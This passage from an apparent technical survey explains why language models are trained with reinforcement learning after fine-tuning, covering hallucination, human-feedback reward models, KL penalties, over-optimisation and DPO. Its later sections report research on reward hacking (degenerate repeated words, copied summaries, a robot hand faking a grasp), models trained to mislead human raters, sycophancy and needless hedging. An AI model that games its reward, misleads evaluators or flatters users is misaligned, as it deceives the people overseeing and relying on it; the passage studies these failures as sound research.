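He and colleagues called this self-recovery. However, they measured the quality, variety and consistency of the language, and a text can become fluent again without becoming accurate. In one of their samples, the model continues its own opening about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam in fluent prose, but makes him a flying instructor at "Moth City" and a pilot of Japanese Zero fighters. In a calculation, a wrong number stays wrong in every later line that uses it, unless the model goes back and corrects it.

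A theoretical objection came from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. The quadratic bound starts from an average error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead studied the loss that supervised fine-tuning really uses, the log-probability of the whole demonstration, and asked how likely the learner is to depart from the expert anywhere in the sequence. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

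$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward, $R$ is the largest total reward a sequence can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If the answer gets a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, $R$ is 1 and the length of the sequence doesn't appear. The proof relies on the learner and the expert going through the same situations until they first disagree. The number of sequences that contain a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and each of these sequences can lose at most $R$.

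This removes the basis for the 37 per cent figure, which assumed a separate 1 per cent risk at every step, however good the demonstrations. In Foster's setting, the risk for the whole sequence falls as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that doesn't depend on length. If the expert varies its choices, as human writers do, the gap shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations.

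The result holds only if the learner could in principle reproduce the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Language models do share parameters across steps, but a model probably cannot exactly reproduce a human expert who knows things it does not. One of Foster and colleagues' own experiments hints at this difficulty. They trained networks to imitate an expert at closing sequences of brackets in the correct order, and the networks fell further behind the expert as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no available model matches the expert, the error of next-token training can exceed the best achievable error by a factor that grows with length, and in the worst case no efficient change to the objective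 helps much.

Compounding error is therefore a real risk for long answers in which every step has to be right, but how serious it is depends on the task and the model, and cannot be determined from the 37 per cent calculation.

### Many valid answers, and no wrong ones

In an April essay, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the language researcher Goldberg (2023) wrote of being puzzled for some time about why demonstrations were not enough. The essay uses "reinforcement learning" to mean any method that learns from an external score.

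The most intuitive argument against relying on demonstrations is that each one contains only one of many good ways to say the same thing. Fine-tuning then penalises the model for other good wordings, and may push it towards phrasing that is harder for it to produce. Goldberg was never convinced that this mattered much, because supervised learning works well in practice. That seems fair, since training on the primes example does favour one wording, but a thousand varied demonstrations do not all favour the same one, and LIMA's uniform style apparently did it no harm.

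Goldberg gave more weight to the lack of negative feedback in demonstrations. A learner that sees only correct examples depends on the teacher to choose them well. If the teacher leaves out an important case, the learner may settle on a wrong rule that fits every example it has seen. A learner that can propose its own answers and is told truthfully which are wrong will discover the mistake.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations discourages wrong answers, but it also discourages good alternatives to the demonstrated answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making the demonstrated token more likely makes the others less likely. This gives no information about which of the others are good.

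*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that negative examples help only if something distinguishes the model's bad answers from its good ones. The paper analyses a variant of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as a good answer and the model's own attempt at the same prompt as a bad one. Despite these negative examples, the expected update is exactly the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because marking every attempt as bad amounts to a constant reward, which cancels out on average.

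That something need not be a human rater. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, extracted a reward from the demonstrations themselves. They fine-tuned a model, saved a copy halfway through, and scored each token by how much more probable the finished model made it than the halfway copy did:

$$\hat r(s,a) \;=\; \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is the token and $s$ is the text before it. In one test, the researchers changed a correct wage calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the score fell at the wrong digit. When they used these scores as the reward for REINFORCE, the models improved on their fine-tuned versions across four base models and four sets of instruction-following tests, with the same prompts and demonstrations throughout. If the result generalises, demonstrations contain more information about mistakes than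 fine-tuning alone uses. The result also counts against the idea that demonstrations and rewards are separate sources of information.

### Answers the model does not know

Goldberg thought all these arguments were less important than one John Schulman made in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. The Decoder, which reported the talk, gives the example of a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, which is *Solo*. If the base model learned this in pretraining, a demonstration of the correct answer teaches it to state what it knows, but otherwise the demonstration teaches it, in effect, to make up a title. Demonstrations can also teach a model to withhold information, if they train it to reply "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

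The argument has four premises. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The people who write demonstrations don't know what it has learned. Training it to state facts it hasn't learned teaches it a general habit of guessing. A reward can discourage this habit because made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly. Schulman allowed that demonstrations could teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but argued that reinforcement learning was needed to teach it when to do so.

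Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Within those limits, Goldberg claimed that the argument "provably holds" and that supervised training teaches a model to lie. That goes too far, because the third premise is about how networks generalise, which only experiments can establish.

Readers of the essay objected immediately. One pointed to a figure in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an assistant trained first on demonstrations and then on human ratings. In that figure, the models tuned only on demonstrations hallucinated (made up information) less than both the base models and the models that went on to reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the figure pooled models of different sizes, and that the disadvantage of reinforcement learning was small and appeared only in the largest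 model.

The figure counts against the view that human-feedback training reliably reduces invention, but it is a poor test of Schulman's argument. OpenAI measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt, and Goldberg had excluded such tasks. The reward also came from raters' preferences, which Schulman said follow what sounds convincing. Raters often lack the information to check a claim, and a ranking does not record how much more accurate the better answer was.

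Another objection was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a network's parameters, so it might add the new fact, as pretraining does, and give the model no reason to learn to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked the model each factual question 170 times, with different examples in the prompt and some random sampling. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

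The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on the test questions. The researchers summarised the relation in a formula that fitted the results closely:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\approx\; 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. So learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. In the most extreme case, the team trained only on unknown facts until the model had memorised them all. The model then answered 56 per cent of a group of test questions that the base model had answered reliably.

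These results support the third premise and also show that the harm is avoidable. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no damage. Removing them from the training set also worked. The researchers used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination. Their setup could not show whether a model learns to say "I don't know", because every question had an answer and the test counted only correct ones.

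Their procedure also undermines the second premise. A developer can find out what a model knows by questioning it repeatedly, and then write demonstrations that match its knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes other research from 2024 which suggests that this could work. A fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions in much the way it learned to respond to them in training, so it guesses if the training responses were guesses, and would presumably be more likely to admit ignorance if they were admissions of ignorance. However, the same review also reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

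Schulman had predicted in the talk that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, and Gudibande's results are consistent with that. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 17 to 10 for the smaller of the two models. But Gudibande's team attributed the fall to a mismatch between conversational training data and a test that expects short answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

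Supervised fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. In one of its examples, three popular models all gave the wrong title for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. On this account, the base model already tends to hallucinate, and fine-tuning can make the tendency weaker or stronger.

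A reward does not remove the tendency automatically either. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains on average by answering only if

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is at least 75 per cent likely to be right. It should always guess if there is no penalty, so the simple check that gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else encourages the guessing that Schulman wanted to remove. Goldberg proposed a graded reward that penalises wrong answers, and warned that it is hard to get right. If the model never says "I don't know" to begin with, no reward can reinforce that response, so Goldberg suggested starting with a few demonstrations of it.

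### When judging is easier than writing

Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it might take them half an hour. Researchers call this difference a generation-verification gap, and many tasks have one. The gap suggests another reason to prefer rewards, since a model may need less data to learn to recognise a good answer than to learn to write one.

Swamy and colleagues proposed this explanation for a puzzling result. In most published tests, the two-stage method (a reward model, then reinforcement learning) works better than training the policy directly on people's preference comparisons, as Direct Preference Optimization does. This is puzzling because direct training seems simpler, and the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Sampling from the policy adds none.

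In an idealised case, the two methods give exactly the same result. Suppose the second stage maximises the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The best policy is then

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp r(x,y')}$$

Any policy $\pi$ can serve as a reward model, with $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the score. Substituting this score into the formula gives back $\pi$, because the probabilities in the denominator add up to 1. So if the reward model can represent only these scores, training it and then optimising against it produces the same policy as training on the comparisons directly.

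The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same optimiser for both methods, to find out what breaks the equivalence in practice. The easier computation that comes from sampling from the current model did not seem to explain reinforcement learning's advantage on its own, and neither did staying closer to the original model or training the reward model on more varied data. The explanation that held up best was the generation-verification gap. If a simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, the reward model can learn that rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best by some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

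"Simple" here describes the rule the network learns, not the network itself, since reward models are often as large as the policies they train. Swamy and colleagues say the explanation has the least evidence against it, but they don't claim to have ruled out the others entirely. They mostly studied comparisons but expect similar reasoning to hold for demonstrations and for programs that check answers.

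The explanation implies that a reward should help less where judging is no easier than answering. For example, a judge checking a date of birth has to know the date too, unless it has reference material or an answer key. Schulman's argument relies on this sort of question, so a learned judge without such help may be least useful for the questions that matter most to his argument.

### What each argument requires

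Researchers often use all five arguments to justify reinforcement learning, but each supports something more specific that can be obtained in at least one other way.

| Argument | What it calls for | How to get it without a policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compound | Practice in situations that the model's own mistakes create | Have an expert correct the model's drafts, as in DAgger |
| Many answers are valid | Tolerance of different wording | Collect more varied demonstrations |
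| Demonstrations omit wrong answers | Judgements of the model's own answers | Train directly on comparisons between them |
| Unknown facts teach guessing | A test of what the model knows | Sample its answers, then filter or rewrite the demonstrations |
| Judging is easier than writing | A judge, and a search for answers that it approves | Sample many answers and fine-tune on the best |

The argument from varied wording is the weakest of the five and the only one that doesn't depend on feedback on the model's output. The other four are arguments against relying on a fixed set of demonstrations whose writers never see the model's answers. None of them strictly requires REINFORCE, PPO or any other particular algorithm.

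The answer depends largely on how reinforcement learning is defined. Fine-tuning on the best of many sampled answers counts as reinforcement learning under Goldberg's broad definition. The mathematics partly supports this view, because the basic policy gradient, without a baseline, also reinforces only the successes. DAgger does not meet even this definition, because the expert provides the right action instead of a score. It also takes the most human work of these methods for long answers, because someone has to be able to write the correction and has to do so again each time the model changes.

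## Human ratings as the first workable reward

People can often recognise a good answer they could not have written, so supporters of human feedback hoped ratings could supply the reward that text generation lacked. But human ratings were expensive, because a single run of reinforcement learning can need millions of scores.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea in 2015. By his account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and many AI safety researchers agreed. Christiano's motive was safety. He eventually wanted to train AI systems on judgements that people make with the help of other AI systems, and he thought that would be hard to make progress on until the simpler version worked. In 2017 he considered simulating the human feedback, but his manager, Dario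 Amodei, persuaded him to use real people straight away.

The first experiments, on video games and simulated robots, went surprisingly well. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford first tried the method on text, using a prototype built on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team, which completed the first language-model project in 2019. That team could start from GPT-2, a pretrained model that already wrote fairly fluent prose. The project's success fits the sceptics' point that reinforcement learning needs a good starting model, although the team had also built much better infrastructure.

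### Turning comparisons into a score

The method has three steps. First, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that asked raters for marks out of ten, which in principle give more information. But two good raters often used the scale differently, and their marks drifted during training as they got used to the model's changing output.

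Next, the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

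If the answers score 2 and 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference matters. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

Training makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

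where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. A surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. With scores of 2 and 1, a vote for the first answer widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, and a vote for the second narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73. If 73 per cent of raters choose the first answer, the two effects balance and the gap stays at 1.

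The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the language model's answers. This limits the expense of human ratings, since the reward model can score any number of new answers without more of them. In the summarising experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, a reward model trained on at most 60,000 human labels scored 2 million attempts.

### The penalty for drifting away

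A reward model learns from the kind of text that raters have seen, and its scores may mean little for anything else. Trainers therefore maximise the reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy has a simple form:

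$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy does not affect the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

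Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 10 per cent, and that answer's reward is 2 higher than that of every alternative. With $\beta = 1$, its weight becomes $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, against 0.9 for the alternatives, so its new probability is $0.74/1.64$, or about 45 per cent. Halving $\beta$ raises it to 86 per cent. But an answer that started at one in a million rises only to about seven in a million at $\beta = 1$. Training with the penalty can therefore greatly increase the probability of answers that the model already produces fairly often, while very unlikely answers stay rare. Choshen and colleagues had found reinforcement learning to be ineffective for such unlikely answers anyway.

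Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, rewarding it for cheerful continuations of fiction. It produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily!", which the reward model evidently scored as cheerful. With the penalty, the text stayed coherent even though nobody had asked the raters to judge coherence.

A bug introduced in a later code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but it now learned to produce the text that raters liked least. The researchers had instructed raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

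### A backflip in under an hour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested whether people could give enough feedback at a reasonable cost. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The learner did not see the real reward. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow.

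In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. A car that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gave the learner little to learn from, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. A person can reward partial success that the designer did not foresee, which partly answers Irpan's objection that a learner may never receive a reward given only for finishing the task.

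The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a formula, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Overall, people judged less than 1 per cent of what the learners did. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human judgement was no longer prohibitively expensive. These figures are encouraging, but each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, and Henderson and colleagues showed later that year that results from one run can be very misleading.

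People had to keep giving feedback during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The comparisons had come from the early policy's play and didn't cover situations that a better policy reached.

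### Summaries that copied

The first language-model project, by Ziegler and colleagues, began with continuing passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. The researchers also trained a model to maximise the score of a program that detects positive product reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human judgements to this one 77 per cent of the time, which suggests that asking people about the actual task was worthwhile.

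Summarising was harder. The team collected 60,000 labels on Reddit posts and another 60,000 on news articles, and had raters compare summaries from the resulting models with several others.

| Compared with | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

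The last row shows that the model had gone wrong by learning to copy. It took 71 per cent of its summary sentences directly from the source for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. It copied with some skill, skipping greetings and other preliminaries, but raters still preferred the source's first three sentences.

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying was an easy way to satisfy them. But accuracy doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler's team suspected that some raters worked quickly and mainly checked whether a summary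 matched the text. When choosing the best of four summaries or continuations, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time and with the raters only about 40 per cent of the time. Random guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement.

The reinforcement learning had therefore worked, but the reward was flawed, as it had been when other researchers trained models on ROUGE. When the reward comes from human raters, though, researchers can retrain them.

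### Better raters, and a comparison with demonstrations

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters detailed training, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. They also stopped collecting labels continuously and instead sent out summaries for comparison in large batches, which left time to catch careless work. Raters now agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

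The models learned from about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, fine-tuned on the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The human-feedback models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for part of their advantage, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the posters' about 65 per cent of the time.

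So models trained on ratings did better than the demonstrations that the other models had learned to imitate. This doesn't show that demonstrations are a poor way to train models, because Reddit users had written these ones casually, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equal amount of high-quality writing for a fair comparison. The missing comparison matters because LIMA got good results with only a thousand carefully prepared examples.

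In the experiment, ROUGE agreed with raters 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the fine-tuned models. On summaries from the human-feedback models, it agreed about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model agreed 62 per cent of the time. ROUGE could detect bad summaries but could not distinguish good ones from better ones. Using the learned reward took much more labour and computation, including thousands of hours of rating and 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model.

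### InstructGPT

These studies had each trained a model for one narrow task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the varied requests that OpenAI's customers typed. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these comparisons, then used PPO to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

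Raters preferred the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3 is only a base model, so a more informative comparison is with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the demonstrations. InstructGPT beat that model about 73 per cent of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the 40 people who produced that data.

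This is good evidence that ratings add something to a given set of demonstrations. But InstructGPT also learned from much more human work than the model it beat, and the experiment cannot show how well a model would have done if the contractors had put the same effort into writing more demonstrations. Christiano himself called human-feedback training a modest improvement over supervised tuning in OpenAI's later models, and thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues instead. Others in the same discussion thought human feedback accounted for most of ChatGPT's success.

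Reinforcement learning took far less computing than pretraining, although its computing needs had seemed to rule it out. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. Training did make the model worse at some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning repaired most of this loss, but a stronger KL penalty did not.

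### Too much of a good score

A reward model copies the raters' judgement imperfectly, so a policy trained to maximise its score will eventually exploit its errors, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they let models move further from their starting point. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the ones with the highest scores were the ones people liked least.

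Measuring it with real people would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the raters. Its "gold" score counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those, and tracked the gold score. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the policy simply generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score follows

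$$R(d) \;=\; d\,(\alpha - \beta_R\, d)$$

and if it learns by reinforcement learning, it follows

$$R(d) \;=\; d\,(\alpha - \beta_R \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta_R$ (unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient) describes how quickly the reward model's mistakes erode it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta_R)$ and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

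The obvious response is to stop training before the peak. In these experiments, the KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early. Training settled at an earlier point on the same curve, and the gold score at a given distance did not improve, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance.

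Developers can also collect new comparisons from the improved policy and retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues found necessary in Pong. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the second formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta_R\, d \log k$. This assumes that each stage behaves like the first, an assumption Gao's team did not test.

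Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they proved in a simplified model that the improvement can grow no faster than roughly

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

and their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this closely. The limit on drift should therefore rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A stricter limit wastes some of the data, and a looser one invites over-optimisation. The returns diminish quickly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 13.8, and the possible gain by only about 22 per cent.

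### Raters who reward what sounds right

Both studies assumed the labels were correct. But raters can be wrong, and a perfect copy of their judgement would repeat their mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand from the 2017 work that learned to satisfy the people watching by only appearing to grasp a ball. Schulman's complaint that raters favour what sounds convincing describes the same problem in text.

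In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a difficult reading question, or its solution to a programming problem, was correct. After human-feedback training, the models persuaded people more often but were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs. Nobody had set out to train a persuasive model, but earning approval for a wrong answer was easier than finding the right one.

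A milder version of the problem is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. In existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

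More recent evidence that raters simply like flattery is weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far the answers in three sets of comparisons agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

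The three sets differed sharply when users made mistaken claims about morals or other people. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge, and developers can change both. Even a small bias in the data could have a large effect, because reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

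Careful instructions to raters can also cause problems. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to reward humility, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged in some of its answers. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated a reply that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the ball's size and weight before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

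### Keeping the preferences and dropping the loop

By 2022 the method required a reward model, a policy, a reference model and a value network, and PPO had to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that much of this machinery was unnecessary. Their method (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

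$$r(x,y) \;=\; \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;+\; \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is impractical to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels out. The policy can then learn from the comparisons directly, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

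In the earlier example, the reward advantage of the favoured answer can be calculated from the change in the policy's probabilities. The favoured answer rose from 10 to 45 per cent, a factor of 4.5, while each alternative fell to 0.61 of its former probability. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.5 and −0.5, and the difference between them is 2, the reward advantage that produced the change.

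DPO still uses human judgements and still limits drift, but the model learns from a fixed set of answers, much as in supervised fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time and PPO 57 per cent. In a separate task, PPO did worse than DPO even when it was given the true reward, so poor optimisation caused at least some of the gap. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters. PPO's results vary widely with the implementation, so a single comparison could not show which method was better. Most of the published tests that Swamy and colleagues later examined favoured the two-stage method. DPO doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. Aouad and colleagues report research from 2024 that found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model.

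DPO uses human ratings to improve a model through an ordinary supervised loss, without reinforcement learning. This suggests that the success of InstructGPT is better evidence for the value of the ratings than for the value of PPO. Unlike PPO, DPO in its basic form does not learn from the current model's own answers.

### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

Both forms remain in use. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler and more stable training. Aouad and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that post-training (everything after pretraining) typically involves a learned approximation of users' preferences, either in a separate reward model or implicitly in the policy.

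Developers can also use an AI judge as the scorer. The judge is another language model that follows a written list of criteria, or rubric, so people can state their preferences once instead of making thousands of comparisons. This is cheaper, but the results depend heavily on the rubric's wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics for 20 qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, that they had selected as likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised these qualities agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played them down. When the researchers picked qualities at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

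## Checkable answers as the reward

Ratings, reward models and rubrics all turn somebody's opinion into a score. In his August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL*, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, argued that this made human feedback a much weaker method than the one behind AlphaGo. He imagined training AlphaGo on human feedback instead. People would pick the Go position they liked better from each pair they were shown. A reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

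Karpathy gave two reasons why this would not have produced a great player. The first is that people's liking for the look of a position is a poor substitute for winning the game. The second is that the reward model would have been trained on only some kinds of position, so the player would soon learn to reach bad ones that happened to score well. Karpathy's example for language models is an assistant that begins answering prompts with "The the the the the". Developers therefore have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand updates, as the work on over-optimisation by Gao and colleagues would also suggest. AlphaGo's training could continue for much longer, because the rules of Go decide who has won.

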